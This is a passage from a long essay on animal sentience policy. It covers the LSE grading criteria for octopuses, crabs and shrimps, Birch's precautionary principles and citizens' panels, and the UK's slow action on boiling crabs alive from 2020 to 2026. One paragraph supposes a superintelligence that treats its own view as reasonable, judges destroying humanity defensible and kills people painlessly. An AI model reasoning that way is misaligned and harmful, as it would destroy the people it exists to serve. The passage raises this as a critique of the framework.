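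| 2. Brain regions | Very high | Very high | Very high | Low | Low |
| 3. Connections | High | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| 4. Painkillers | High | Very high | Medium | Medium | Low |
| 5. Trade-offs | Medium | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| 6. Self-protection | Very high | Very high | Medium | Low | Low |
| 7. Learning | Very high | High | Low | Low | Medium |
| 8. Valuing relief | High | Very low | Very low | Very low | Very low |
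| **High or very high** | **7** | **5** | **2** | **1** | **1** |
| **Evidence of sentience** | **Very strong** | **Strong** | **Some** | **Unknown** | **Unknown** |

Octopuses fall short only on the criterion for trade-offs. Some of the evidence for criterion 3 comes from Robyn Crook, who injected acetic acid into pygmy octopuses and recorded activity in the nerves that connect the arms to the brain. The activity continued after the injection until a local anaesthetic stopped it, so signals from the injury were travelling towards the brain.

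True crabs score five, the lowest score that counts as strong evidence of sentience, although the connection between their nociceptors and their brains is poorly documented. Some of the evidence is behavioural. Crump, Browning and colleagues report in *Invertebrate sentience and sustainable seafood* that edible crabs tend and shield the wound after a claw is removed.

Shrimp farmers often cut off the eyestalks of breeding females to make them produce eggs. Whiteleg shrimps recoil and swim erratically when this happens, and a species of river prawn flicks its tail and rubs the wound. A local anaesthetic reduced these reactions in both species. The drug may have eased pain, but it may also have made the animals less responsive to everything. Such doubts help explain why neither kind of shrimp gets more than medium confidence on criterion 4. The foreword to the LSE review describes the evidence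 for caridean shrimps as substantial, but the review's table supports only the next grade down.

Hardly anyone has studied nautiluses for signs of sentience. Even the one criterion they satisfy depends on evidence from other molluscs and on their shared evolution, and in a later update Schnell and colleagues still gave them one out of eight. Birch and his co-authors were never highly confident in their review that an animal failed a criterion. An octopus's score of seven and a nautilus's score of one therefore partly reflect how much each has been studied.

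An industry could keep its animals in the "unknown" grade by never paying for research into their sentience. Fish farms raised between 210 and 530 billion shrimps and prawns in 2017, according to Crump and colleagues, yet scientists had barely studied shrimp sentience. To avoid penalising animals that scientists had neglected, the reviewers advised the government to treat all cephalopods and decapods as sentient, and Parliament wrote both groups into a new Act in 2022. Much of the evidence about mammals comes from rats, but the reviewers pointed out that lawmakers had never demanded separate proof for every mammal.

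### From grades to duties

A grade summarises the evidence about crabs but doesn't determine what people owe them. In *The Edge of Sentience*, Birch derives duties from three principles. He kept the principles modest in their demands so that people of any major religion or reasonable moral theory could accept them.

Under the first, people should at least avoid causing gratuitous suffering to sentient beings, whether intentionally, recklessly or negligently. Suffering is gratuitous if the activity that causes it is indefensible, or if people do not take proportionate precautions against it. A precaution is proportionate if it is neither too weak nor too burdensome for the risk.

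The second principle extends this duty to doubtful cases, called "sentience candidates". A being is a candidate if the evidence shows a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and is detailed enough for people to identify risks to its welfare and design precautions. Anyone who puts a candidate at risk without considering precautions is reckless or negligent. People may disagree about which precautions are proportionate, but they should reach a decision rather than leave the matter open indefinitely. This rule is meant to prevent delays like Fred Peart's in 1966, when he responded to the Brambell committee by saying that research generally had to come before comprehensive standards.

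Under the third principle, people should decide what is proportionate through an informed, democratic and inclusive process, and should revisit the decision periodically and whenever important new evidence appears.

Birch uses crabs to show how the second principle works. A person responsible for slaughtering crabs is negligent if they have never looked at the evidence, and reckless if they know of a realistic possibility that crabs suffer but refuse to take proportionate precautions. Sincerely believing that crabs feel nothing is no defence. A crab's status as a candidate depends on the published evidence, so an agent that lowers its own credence from 0.1 to 0.01 because the higher figure is inconvenient does not escape the duty to take precautions.

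Birch sorts beings into three groups.

| Group | Test | Examples | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentience candidate | Realistic possibility of sentience, and enough evidence to design precautions | All adult vertebrates; octopuses, squid and cuttlefish; crabs, lobsters and caridean shrimps; adult insects | People must consider precautions |
| Investigation priority | Falls short, but research could plausibly make it a candidate, and human activity affects it | Penaeid shrimps, insect larvae, spiders, snails and slugs, nematode worms | Scientists should study it urgently |
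| Neither | No credible case for sentience on present evidence | Single-celled organisms, tissue samples, a body after brain death | No duty under the framework |

A candidate does not have to be probably sentient, but there must be some positive evidence that it is. Birch rejects taking precautions whenever sentience cannot be ruled out, because we understand sentience so poorly that everything would qualify. Because he requires evidence, he listed penaeid shrimps only as a priority for research in 2024, although the 2021 review had recommended that the law treat them as sentient along with all other decapods.

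### Deciding what is proportionate

Earlier writers had suggested that people should reduce animal suffering as far as "reasonably possible". Birch rejects this wording because it is always reasonably possible to stop an activity that harms animals, such as farming them or even driving, which kills many by accident. There is no general agreement that people must stop, so he proposes a standard that more people can accept, which is that they must do enough to reduce the suffering, given the evidence and their reasons for carrying on.

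To decide what is enough, Birch proposes four tests, which he calls PARC from their initials. They can be illustrated with a ban on boiling crabs alive unless someone has stunned them first:

- **Permissibility in principle** concerns whether a society may adopt such a measure at all. Few people would claim a right to boil a conscious crab.
- **Adequacy** concerns whether the measure reduces the risk enough. This is open to question, since the LSE reviewers found that electrical stunning weakens the nervous system's response to boiling water without wholly abolishing it.
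- **Reasonable necessity** concerns whether a lighter burden would do. An advisory leaflet would be cheaper, but cooks could ignore it. A ban on eating crabs would remove the risk, but people who accept crab fishing would say that it goes further than necessary.
- **Consistency** concerns whether the measure fits the way a society treats similar risks. Most people would be horrified to see someone boil a bird alive, so a society that permits this for crabs needs a reason for the difference.

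Birch thinks it would be proportionate to ban slaughter methods that needlessly prolong suffering, such as boiling crabs without stunning them. He also supports a ban on octopus farming, and licences for companies that want to farm insects or other animals not covered by welfare rules. The stunning rule reaches only level 2 of restraint, since people would go on killing and eating crabs. The octopus ban would reach level 4, but the industry has hardly begun, so banning it would be much cheaper than closing an established one. The framework also allows level 1, since Birch accepts that if scientists found enough evidence to make dust mites sentience candidates, people might look for precautions and conclude that none is proportionate.

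### Citizens' panels

Birch would have a panel of ordinary citizens apply the PARC tests. Scientists can estimate how much a crab may suffer, but they are not trained to weigh that suffering against a fishing community's income. If they do so anyway, they decide the matter by their private values, without public scrutiny. Birch thinks this happened when British scientists recommended closing schools in March 2020, because their advice depended on an unstated comparison of harm to children with harm to people vulnerable to COVID-19. He does not think ethicists should settle such questions either.

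A panel should have at least 150 members who are representative of the population. They would hear the evidence together, discuss it in groups of 10 to 25, and meet again to vote. They could also add members to speak for animals. Elected politicians could then adopt, amend or reject the panel's recommendations.

Birch's confidence in panels comes partly from taking part in public discussions of genome editing in farm animals for the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body. The members of the public accepted the experts' science but often disagreed with their values. The council's expert report called intensive farming "entrenched" and treated this as a reason to think about altering animals to suit their conditions. Birch recalls that the members of the public saw that this approach might reinforce a trend that ought to be reversed. His account is encouraging, though it is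 one participant's impression.

The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects that people outside a panel would have to defer to its decision without hearing the reasons for it. She imagines a panel that becomes convinced that a law mandating veganism is needed while the public remains opposed. Birch replies that such a law is so far from any existing consensus that deferring to a panel on it would never be appropriate. This answers Lafont's example by narrowing what a panel can achieve, so that it may influence how people kill crabs but has little authority over whether they do.

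### Sebo's lower threshold

Jeff Sebo starts with probability instead of a list of criteria. His expected value principle underlies the condition p × h > c. In *Moral Consideration for AI Systems by 2030* (2023), he and Robert Long argue that people should give moral consideration to any being with a non-negligible chance of being conscious, using one in a thousand as a working threshold.

The two approaches differ most over animals that researchers have neglected. Birch treats the lack of research on nautiluses as a reason to do more, because nobody can design precautions for an animal without knowing what harms it. On Sebo's approach, anyone who thinks a nautilus has at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of being conscious must already give it some moral weight. People who catch nautiluses are not exempt just because nobody has looked for evidence of consciousness, since that alone does not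 justify a probability near zero.

A duty to give weight can still require very little. If p is 0.001 and h is 100, the expected wrong is 0.1, and any precaution with a burden greater than this fails the condition for restraint. Large numbers of animals change the result. A probability of 0.001 applied to the 210 billion shrimps at the low end of the estimate for 2017 gives an expected 210 million sentient animals. The approach therefore covers far more beings than Birch's, but it still lets the agent decide whether its own estimate meets the threshold.

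### Are the criteria too lax?

The LSE reviewers offered their grading scheme as a rule of thumb and did not derive the threshold of five from any theory. In *Defending and refining the Birch et al. (2021) precautionary framework*, Fischer, Gottlieb and colleagues (2025) defend the threshold with a historical comparison. In 1970 the United States extended its Animal Welfare Act to warm-blooded animals, including birds. Fischer and colleagues applied the eight criteria to the research available in 1969, most of it on pigeons, and found that birds satisfied only three with high confidence. If lawmakers were right to protect birds on that evidence, a threshold of five is not reckless. Cockroaches, termites, flies and mosquitoes now satisfy six criteria.

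Fischer and his co-authors argue that people had more reason to doubt that birds could feel in 1970 than they do now, since behaviourism was still influential and many scientists thought consciousness required a neocortex. This answers the possible objection that lawmakers already had good reason to think birds could feel, whatever the laboratory evidence. But the Act left out birds used in research and farming, for what Fischer and his co-authors call political reasons. Because it protected birds mainly where doing so required little sacrifice, it is a weak precedent for anyone who wants caution to restrain a large industry.

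Sceptics also point to people and animals that meet several criteria without being conscious. Unconscious people have nociceptors, integrative brain regions and the connections between them, and they respond to painkillers. They therefore meet four of the eight criteria, one short of the threshold. Rats without a working forebrain still protect an injured part of the body in flexible ways, and cats in the same condition can learn simple associations. Fischer and colleagues accept these findings but reply that "strong evidence" here means evidence strong enough to justify precautions. They add that we should expect some false alarms from a precautionary rule, because a rule that never raised one would miss many animals that suffer.

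They nevertheless suggest three ways to reduce false alarms. First, failing a careful test should count against sentience. Under the present scheme, an animal that fails one scores zero, the same as an animal that nobody has tested. Second, the criteria could have different weights. A preference for painkillers might be worth two points and associative learning one. Third, the points could depend on the strength of the evidence, with weak evidence earning a quarter of them and robust evidence all of them. An animal with weak evidence of the preference and robust evidence of learning would then score 0.5 + 1 = 1.5.

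The last change would make better use of evolutionary relationships. There are no direct data on nociceptors in fleas, but every insect that scientists have examined has at least some of the relevant genes, so fleas very probably have them too. This kind of inference works poorly for other traits, such as social living, which evolved three times within one subfamily of bees and disappeared as many as twelve times. Fischer and his co-authors expect these changes to affect which precautions insects deserve, but not whether they deserve any.

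A sceptic can accept that conclusion. Shelley Adamo, a biologist who doubts that insects feel pain, reports taking precautions with the insects in her laboratory. Her case suggests that some people act on a possibility they consider unlikely, at least when the precautions are easy to take.

### Neutrality, pain and the lowest common denominator

Birch hoped that people could use his framework without first agreeing on a theory of consciousness. In *Walking the Tightrope* (2026), Farhan Lakhany argues that the framework cannot be both neutral and useful. Birch accepts that reasonable people may hold biopsychism, the view that all living things are conscious. But he excludes plants and single-celled organisms because there is no evidence of the scientific kind he requires, and a biopsychist thinks that evidence is irrelevant. Requiring it therefore takes a side against biopsychism, but if Birch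 admitted every living thing, the framework would give no guidance.

Birch's book partly answers this, since a biopsychist can hold the view privately and still agree that policy should for now rely on theories with more evidence. In *Sentience and the science-policy nexus* (2025), he says the book is about decisions that force people to draw a practical line. That defends the line as a reasonable compromise but doesn't make the line neutral, because a different judge could draw it elsewhere.

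Nicola Clayton, who wrote the foreword to the LSE review, and Willa Lane make a different complaint in *Dimensional welfare beyond pain* (2026), which is that the LSE criteria mainly detect pain, although Birch himself insists that sentience is more than pain. Clayton and Lane propose keeping the criteria to establish that an animal has a welfare to protect, then using an earlier framework, which describes conscious experience along five dimensions, to work out what else matters to it. A law that dealt only with pain would miss the poor welfare of captive octopuses in small, bare tanks. Crump and his co-authors note that these octopuses have nothing to explore and show signs of stress, even if nobody injures them.

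John Adenitire, in *Animal ethics and the lowest common denominator* (2026), objects to the search for consensus itself. He argues that if a principle must be acceptable to every reasonable view, it can protect animals only as much as the views that give them the least weight allow, and Birch includes views that deny animals any moral status. Birch concedes that his principles are thin, but replies that a stricter standard would lose the general agreement that gives the framework its authority, and that individuals remain free to do more than the principles require.

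Tomasz Żuradzki, in *The varieties of precaution* (2026), wants a fuller account of why failing to recognise a sentient being is worse than protecting something that feels nothing. He also notes that different kinds of risk aversion lead to different policies. A cautious agent could be trying to avoid causing suffering or trying to avoid wasting resources.

### Where the stronger party judges its own case

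Animals cannot take part in any stage of this procedure, so humans make every decision, including those that affect their own interests.

| Step | What humans decide |
|---|---|
| Choosing the criteria | Which traits count as signs of sentience |
| Paying for research | Which animals have a chance of a high grade |
| Setting the threshold | How much evidence creates a duty |
| Forming the panel | Whether anyone speaks for the animals |
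| Applying the PARC tests | How large a burden is too large |
| Judging the activity | Whether the use itself is defensible |

Simon Leadbeater, commenting on the 2017 proposal, complained that it remained human-centred. Birch accepts part of this charge about citizens' panels, since the first members would all be human and nothing would compel them to invite anyone to represent animals. He argues that the choice to widen moral concern must realistically come from the people who hold power.

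The last row of the table has the greatest effect. Birch calls an activity indefensible only if no well-developed view within the range of reasonable disagreement could justify it. Torturing an animal for fun is indefensible by this test, but farming and animal research are not, because at least one reasonable view offers a strong reason for them. People involved in an activity that passes the test must take proportionate precautions, but any suffering that remains is by definition not gratuitous, even if it is severe and affects billions of animals. Fischer and his co-authors observe that chickens have basic legal protection, yet farmers still keep them in extraordinary numbers and at very high densities.

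A superintelligence could follow the same procedure with humans in the place of animals. Humans satisfy the LSE criteria, so it would have to recognise them as sentience candidates and consider precautions. Much would depend on whose views it counted as reasonable. If it used the religious and moral traditions that Birch has in mind, it would find hardly any that could justify destroying humanity. If it counted its own view as reasonable, one argument it found convincing would be enough to make destroying humanity defensible. Its remaining duty would be to prevent unnecessary suffering, which it could meet by killing people painlessly.

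## Applying the procedure to crabs and lobsters in Britain, 2020 to 2026

From 2020 the British government followed something close to Birch's procedure. It asked whether decapods and cephalopods were sentient, and it accepted the LSE review's finding that the evidence was strong. We can therefore see how a dominant agent acted once it no longer officially doubted that these animals were sentient. The clearest case is the killing of crabs and lobsters, because cooks often boil them alive although quicker methods exist.

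### From the commission to the Act

The Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (Defra) commissioned the review in 2020. Birch and his co-authors graded the evidence. According to Plant Based News' *Will The UK Finally Ban Boiling Crabs Alive For Food?*, they also recommended that the government ban live boiling, declawing (in which fishers remove the claws of a living crab), and the sale of live decapods to people who are not expert at handling them.

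On 19 November 2021, the day the review came out, Defra announced that it was extending the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Bill to decapods and cephalopods. In the announcement, quoted in TRT World's *Lobsters, octopi, crabs recognised as ‘sentient beings’ by UK bill*, the department and its ministers said, "There will be no direct impact on the shellfish catching or restaurant industry." The extension was meant only to ensure that future decisions took account of the animals' welfare.

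The assurance was accurate, because the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 puts duties only on the government. It creates no offence of cruelty to a crab and requires nothing of fishers or cooks. Ministers must maintain an Animal Sentience Committee, a body of experts that can report, during or after a policy's development, on whether ministers have properly considered its effects on animals as sentient beings. A minister must reply to Parliament within three months of a report but does not have to follow the committee's advice.

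### An older rule and a new argument

A different law already restricted how people kill invertebrates. The Welfare of Animals at the Time of Killing Regulations (2015 in England, 2014 in Wales) forbid anyone killing an animal from causing it "any avoidable pain, distress or suffering", and require that person to have the knowledge and skill to do the job humanely. This part of the regulations had little practical effect for crabs while officials did not accept that crabs could suffer.

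The Animal Law Foundation, a charity, argued that the 2022 Act had changed this. UK Human Rights Blog's *Decapod Crustaceans under the Law* (2026) summarises the argument in a letter that the charity and its allies sent to the Welsh Government:

1. The regulations forbid avoidable suffering when people kill decapods.
2. Parliament has recognised that decapods are sentient, so they can suffer.
3. Boiling a conscious crab or lobster can take several minutes and causes significant suffering.
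4. A competent person can split a lobster lengthwise in no more than ten seconds, kill a crab by spiking it in two places, or stun either animal with electricity.
5. The suffering is therefore avoidable, and boiling the animals alive is already unlawful.

A defendant could reply that the 2022 Act defines "animal" for the committee's work and does not alter older regulations. But the argument depends only on decapods being able to suffer, which a court could accept from the LSE review. A cook might also plead that the suffering was unavoidable because the kitchen had no stunner and nobody trained to use a knife, but the requirement of knowledge and skill makes that a weak defence.

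The foundation put its case to Defra and said it would go to court if necessary, according to Restaurant Online's *Live boiling of crustaceans ruled incompatible with welfare law* (2025). Despite "ruled" in the headline, the article describes a government policy paper, not a court judgment. The Shellfish Association of Great Britain, an industry body, accepts in *Crustacean Welfare* (2026) that the law "suggests" the regulations apply to decapods, but complains that the government has never told businesses or consumers what this means in practice.

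### The promises of 2025 and 2026

Defra responded on 22 December 2025 with its *Animal welfare strategy for England* (2025). In it, Defra promises guidance on which ways of killing decapods comply with the existing regulations, "including by clarifying that live boiling is not an acceptable killing method", and research into how live decapods travel through the supply chain. The strategy itself prohibits nothing, and none of its actions on decapods covers declawing.

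A week earlier, ministers had turned down another of the LSE recommendations. The Defra minister Angela Eagle was asked whether the government would ban the sale of live decapods to the public, and she replied that it had no plans to (Parallel Parliament, *Shellfish*, 2025).

Many news outlets reported the strategy as a ban. Semafor's *England will ban boiling lobsters alive* (2025) reported that a ban was coming under new rules. The headline on the Spanish site OKDIARIO, *Reino Unido prohíbe hervir langostas y pulpos vivos*, says that the United Kingdom "prohibits" boiling live lobsters and octopuses, although Defra's promise concerns only decapods. The Staff Canteen, a trade magazine for chefs, was more careful. Its article *UK government maintains plan to end boiling of live crustaceans* explained that the strategy contained no ban or timetable, and that restaurants had received no guidance.

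Wales followed in 2026. Neve, in *Welsh Government considers legislation to prevent lobsters being boiled alive*, quotes the government as telling the foundation that boiling animals alive "is not considered an acceptable method of slaughter". The headline again overstates the facts, because the minister, Llyr Gruffydd, announced only that an expert committee would review the welfare of decapods throughout the supply chain and did not promise a new law. Mike Hedges, a member of the Welsh parliament, adds in *The Welsh Government says boiling lobsters alive is wrong* that Wales is working with Defra on the guidance and that restaurants in Wales still boil lobsters alive.

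On 31 March 2026, Eagle told Parliament that the guidance was "under development" and gave no date for it (Parallel Parliament, *Cephalopods and Shellfish*, 2026). There is no official confirmation that Defra has published it since, so it is safest to treat the guidance as a promise.

| Matter | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| The Animal Sentience Committee and ministers' duty to reply to it | Binding since 2022 |
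| No avoidable suffering when people kill decapods | Binding under the killing regulations, but officials have long left "avoidable" unexplained |
| Guidance that live boiling is unacceptable | Promised; publication unconfirmed |
| A law that expressly bans live boiling | None |
| A ban on selling live decapods to the public | In December 2025 ministers had no plans for one |
| A ban on declawing | Not among the strategy's actions |

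Britain has not passed a ban on live boiling, but the practice may still be illegal under existing regulations. Guidance would not change the law. The government would use it to tell local authorities, which enforce the regulations, how to interpret them, but a court could still disagree with that interpretation.

### The laws that leave decapods out

The committee that the 2022 Act created has itself pointed out how little else changed. The Animal Sentience Committee's *Welfare implications of legislative differences in the definition of ‘animals’*, signed in January 2026, compares the definitions of "animal" in British law and calls the discrepancies scientifically unjustifiable. The committee lists four laws that it thinks Parliament or ministers should extend to decapods:

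- **The Animal Welfare Act 2006**, the main law against cruelty, covers only vertebrates. It already gives ministers the power to add invertebrates by regulation, so they could include crabs without a new Act.
- **The Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986** covers vertebrates and cephalopods. A researcher can perform a painful experiment on a lobster without a licence, an ethical review or any weighing of harm against benefit.
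- **The Welfare of Farmed Animals Regulations 2007** set standards for the keeping of farm animals, but not decapods.
- **The Veterinary Surgeons Act 1966** leaves people with no veterinary training free to treat decapods.

Ministers have not accepted these proposals. In the answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Shellfish* (2026), Eagle said the government had made no decision about decapods and the 2006 Act "whilst the evidence base is being built". The Home Office, which regulates animal experiments, endorses voluntary standards for decapods. In June 2026 it was also exploring "a clear roadmap towards consideration of the potential future inclusion" of decapods in the 1986 Act, according to Parallel Parliament's *Animal Experiments* (2026).

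On 26 November 2026, 126 academics and professionals asked Defra's ministers to turn legal recognition into consistent protection. One of them, Walter Veit, notes in *Breaking News* (2026) that there is still no set process for deciding when new evidence about other animals, such as insects, should lead to a review of their legal status. Birch's third principle requires regular reviews of this kind.

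### How far restraint has gone

On the scale from 0 to 4, the government has spent five years at level 1.

| Stage | What it changed for the animals | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Commission of the review, 2020 | Nothing | 0 |
| Acceptance of the review and the Act, 2021 to 2022 | The state acknowledged that they can suffer | 1 |
| Industry welfare codes, 2024 | Gentler handling by businesses that choose to follow them | 1 in law, 2 where businesses comply |
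| Strategy for England, December 2025 | Nothing yet; it promised guidance on killing | 1, with a promise of 2 |
| Welsh statement, 2026 | Nothing yet; Wales joined the work on guidance | 1, with a promise of 2 |
| The guidance, if cooks follow it | A quicker or less painful death | 2 |

Of the three recommendations on boiling, declawing and live sale, ministers expressly declined only the one on live sale. It came nearest to level 3 because it would have limited who could buy the animals. None of the promised measures would reduce the number of decapods that people kill. Faunalytics' *Benchmarking Industry Progress On Decapod Welfare* puts that number at more than 420 million caught in the United Kingdom each year, with a further 5 billion imported. The Shellfish Association expects the guidance to cover only larger crustaceans killed on land, and to leave out prawns and shrimps. British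 rules on killing also cannot protect imported prawns that were killed abroad.

Some businesses have gone further than the government. Industry, officials and animal welfare groups worked on the *Codes of Practice for the Welfare of Crabs, Lobsters, Crawfish and Nephrops* (2024), which make businesses responsible for the animals' welfare while they control them. (Nephrops are langoustines.) According to the Shellfish Association of Great Britain, all the major British processors already electrically stun crustaceans before cooking them, and the main supermarkets stopped selling them alive years ago.

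Figures from Crustacean Compassion, a campaign group that assessed 30 companies, are less complete. Kaye reports in *Supermarkets move to end sale of live lobsters and crabs* that 19 of the 30 have policies against selling live crustaceans. The trade site Fish Focus reports that 19 have published policies on electrical stunning, but some of these may commit a company only to a trial. Plant Based News, which favours a ban, calls live boiling the most common method of slaughter in the country. This is hard to reconcile with the Shellfish Association's account of the large processors, though it may be true of kitchens.

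### What a stunner costs

Small restaurants and fishmongers would bear most of the burden of new guidance. OKDIARIO reports that David Jarrad, chief executive of the Shellfish Association, put the price of a stunner at about £3,500. The figure is second-hand, and the association has a reason to stress the expense. Its own statement of January 2026 gives no price but mentions "significant discounts" for members. The calculation below is therefore only a rough guide.

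Suppose a £3,500 stunning machine lasts ten years. A busy seafood business that kills 5,000 crabs and lobsters a year, or about 14 a day, would stun 50,000 animals with it, at 7 pence each before electricity, repairs and staff time. A small restaurant that kills 250 a year would stun 2,500, at £1.40 each. The restaurant would pay 20 times as much per animal, although its animals are just as likely to feel pain.

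These figures can go into the condition p × h > c if we express the wrong in money. Let h be the extra wrong of boiling an animal conscious instead of stunned, and let p be 0.9, since the state has accepted that crabs are sentient. If the busy business refuses to pay 7 pence, it is acting as though h were less than 7 ÷ 0.9, or about 8 pence. Few people who believed that a crab spends two minutes in severe pain would value preventing it at less than 8 pence. The people running the business may not have done this calculation, or the result may not motivate them.

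The trade has objections besides cost. Jarrad warned that many restaurants might buy frozen shellfish from abroad instead of a stunner, so that British fishers would lose business and the animals might be no better off. James Chiavarini, who owns restaurants in London, called electrocution absurd and predicted that no restaurant would do it. Chefs worry about the texture of the meat, and cooks have traditionally boiled shellfish alive to avoid food poisoning. Neither concern seems to rule out stunning a lobster moments before it goes into the pot, and large processors already sell crustaceans that they stunned first. The Shellfish Association of Great Britain also complains that Defra settled the main aims of the guidance before consulting the industry, assessed the financial effects only minimally, and had not shown it the results.

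The objections about machines are much weaker because a business can do without one. The association itself expects the guidance to let cooks spike crabs and split lobsters, which requires a knife and some training, so a restaurant that kills five lobsters a week does not have to spend £3,500 on a machine. A chef may still dislike the work or do it badly, and a clumsy cut could also hurt the animal.

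### Switzerland, Norway and New Zealand

Other countries acted sooner. The association lists New Zealand, Switzerland, Austria and Norway as the only countries with formal nationwide controls on the treatment of crustaceans. Since 2018, Swiss law has required cooks to stun lobsters before killing them. New Zealand's Animal Welfare Act of 1999 and Norway's of 2009 protect crabs and lobsters, but Britain's Act of 2006 still does not. OKDIARIO states that all four countries ban live boiling, but it also reports a British ban that does not exist, so it is poor evidence of the exact rules elsewhere.

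These governments made their rules before the LSE team had reviewed the evidence, which shows that a government can act without proof. Switzerland could adopt its rule easily because it has no coast and no lobster fishers to object, but Norway and New Zealand adopted theirs despite having large fishing industries. Still, requiring a different method of killing takes a country only to level 2, and its fishers can catch as many lobsters as before.

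### What could explain the delay

Just over four years passed between Defra's acceptance of the review and its promise of guidance on boiling. Doubt about sentience cannot explain the gap, because the government had officially resolved that doubt in 2021. Public opinion doesn't seem to explain it either. Restaurant Online cites a YouGov poll in which almost 80% of the British public considered it unacceptable to boil decapods alive if they experience pain. Because the question was conditional, people who were unsure about the pain could answer as though it were real.

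Ministers say that they need more evidence, much as Fred Peart did in 1966. This is reasonable for some questions. Defra admits that it knows little about how live crabs travel from the boat to the kitchen, and the research it commissioned on this was due to finish in 2026. But in 2021 the LSE team had already identified faster ways to kill the animals. Hedges criticises his own country's government on this point. He welcomes a review of the whole supply chain but argues that it is no reason to postpone a decision on boiling.

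Ordinary politics could also explain the delay. The government changed hands in 2024, and officials spent time consulting the trade. A rule about kitchens is hard to enforce, and local authorities have other things to inspect. Any of these could slow down a government that cared a good deal about crabs. They explain less well why it didn't publish even a page of advice, which would have taken little effort.

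Defra's 2021 assurance may be another reason. Ministers recognised decapods on terms that required nothing of the industry, and recognition may have passed easily for that reason. Guidance that cooks must stop boiling crabs would directly affect restaurants, after Defra had told them to expect no direct impact.

This case is less decisive between the two rival predictions than it looks, because the evidence for crabs is strong and a better death is usually cheap, so both views predict restraint without a long delay. The contrast between processors and small restaurants is more informative. Both had access to the same evidence, but generally only the processors stunned the animals, and stunning costs them far less per animal. This fits the view that people are gentle when it is cheap. But processors also supply supermarkets that have reputations to protect, and the trade itself gives quality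 and profit as reasons to treat live shellfish well, so processors may stun crabs for reasons other than concern for their pain.

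## Comparing cases by what restraint would have cost

Both rival predictions were that people would show restraint in killing crabs in Britain, so this single case can't distinguish them. Distinguishing them requires cases that vary both in the evidence and in what people would lose by changing or ending a use of animals, such as money, food or medical knowledge.

### How many animals people kill

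Governments count farmed mammals and birds and report the totals to the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026) uses these reports to put the number killed for food in 2024 at 87.9 billion. That is 1.85% more than in 2023, while the human population grew by 0.87%. Our World in Data's *More than 80 billion land animals are slaughtered for meat every year* reports that the number has risen continuously for 60 years.

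Governments report fish by weight, so researchers have to estimate how many there are. *Estimating global numbers of farmed fishes killed for food annually* (Mood, Lara and colleagues, 2023) divides each country's tonnage of each species by the typical weight of that species at slaughter. For example, 1,000 tonnes of a fish killed at between half a kilogram and a kilogram is between one and two million fish. The researchers found usable weights for 91 species, which made up 81% of the tonnage, and extrapolated for the rest. Fishcount, a project to which two of them belong, has since updated the figures and published similar ones for crustaceans and wild fish.

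| Animals | Killed or caught in a year | Range | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmed land animals | 87.9 billion (2024) | Reported counts | Rising for 60 years |
| Farmed fish | 133 billion (2022) | 86 to 181 billion | Up nine-fold from 1990 to 2019 |
| Farmed crustaceans | 630 billion (2022) | 310 to 950 billion | Up from 550 billion in 2020 |
| Wild-caught fish | Average for 2000 to 2019 | 1.1 to 2.2 trillion | Catch by weight roughly flat |

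About half of the wild fish go into fishmeal and oil, as Fishcount notes, and much of that feeds farmed animals. The range for crustaceans is wide because shrimps vary widely in size. Fishcount's *Numbers of farmed decapod crustaceans* gives a lower estimate of 430 billion for 2017, but it used less data, so some of the apparent growth may come from better counting. Reported production by weight rose by about a third over the same five years.

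Fish farming therefore expanded while scientists were publishing evidence that fish feel pain. This doesn't prove that people ignored the evidence. Asia accounted for 88% of the growth in tonnage, incomes and populations were rising, and nobody knows how many fish farms there would be without the trout experiments. Totals of animals killed can also mislead because people have been eating more small animals. The number of chickens and ducks killed per person keeps rising, while the numbers of cattle and pigs per person seem to be levelling off. Someone who switches from beef to chicken eats far more animals, whatever they think about the minds of cattle and chickens.

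How people kill farmed fish is a better test, since stunning a fish first doesn't reduce the supply of food. The World Organisation for Animal Health, which sets international standards, recommends stunning and advises against leaving fish to suffocate or chilling them in iced water. Most farmed fish still die in air or ice slurry without being stunned. Mood and her co-authors found that 70–72% had no legal welfare protection at slaughter, and that fewer than 1% had any protection written specifically for fish. Part of the reason is a lack of knowledge, since researchers have published settings for automatic stunning machines only for species that make up 20–24% of farmed fish. But those species still account for at least 25 billion fish a year.

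Farming may grow fastest among the animals for which the evidence is weakest. *Forecasting farmed animal numbers in 2033* projects that people will kill about 4 trillion more farmed insects in 2033 than in 2023, and 230 billion more shrimps. The insect estimate ranges from 1.7 to 13.3 trillion, so the forecast is little more than an informed guess.

### Banning farms that nobody has built

The evidence for sentience in octopuses is among the strongest for any invertebrate, and lawmakers have acted on it quickly. In 2024, Washington State became the first place in the world to ban octopus farming, according to Food Ingredients First's *Coalition urges Japan to rethink octopus farming research support*. California followed with a ban that also covers the sale of farmed octopus, though neither state had a commercial octopus farm when it passed its ban.

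Supporters of these laws say openly that they want to ban octopus farming before it starts. The memo for a similar New York bill says the state has no octopus farms and the bill aims to keep it that way (Shore News Network, *New York Wants to Ban Octopus Farming*). Senator Lisa Murkowski, who co-sponsors a federal bill, wants to stop American companies from taking up the practice "before it takes root" (quoted in Species Unite, *Protect Octopuses from Commercial Farming in the U.S*). Colombia's bill would also ban imports from farms abroad (Herbivore Club (2026), *Colombia Wants to Ban an Industry Before It Starts*).

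Mexico's bill is different because a farm already operates there, at Sisal in Yucatán, though it is tiny. Wilkins reports in *Efforts Grow to Ban Octopus Farming* that its commercial branch sells an average of 388 octopuses every four months, or fewer than 1,200 a year. About half the animals die before sale, roughly a third of them from cannibalism.

The largest planned farm was in the Canary Islands, where the Spanish company Nueva Pescanova hoped to produce 3,000 tonnes a year, or about a million octopuses. Plant Based News' *World's First Commercial Octopus Farm Plans Scrapped After Opposition* (2026) reports that the port authority has confirmed the project is over. Campaigners credit public pressure, though the deaths at Sisal suggest that octopuses would be hard to farm profitably in any case.

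Octopus fishing is a useful comparison with octopus farming because the animal and the evidence are the same. Fisheries catch roughly 350,000 tonnes of octopus a year, more than a hundred times what the Canary Islands farm would have produced. The New York bill expressly leaves wild-caught octopus legal, and the federal bill covers only farmed octopus. So lawmakers have gone straight to level 4 for farming, which hardly exists, and stayed at level 0 for fishing, which kills nearly all the octopuses people eat.

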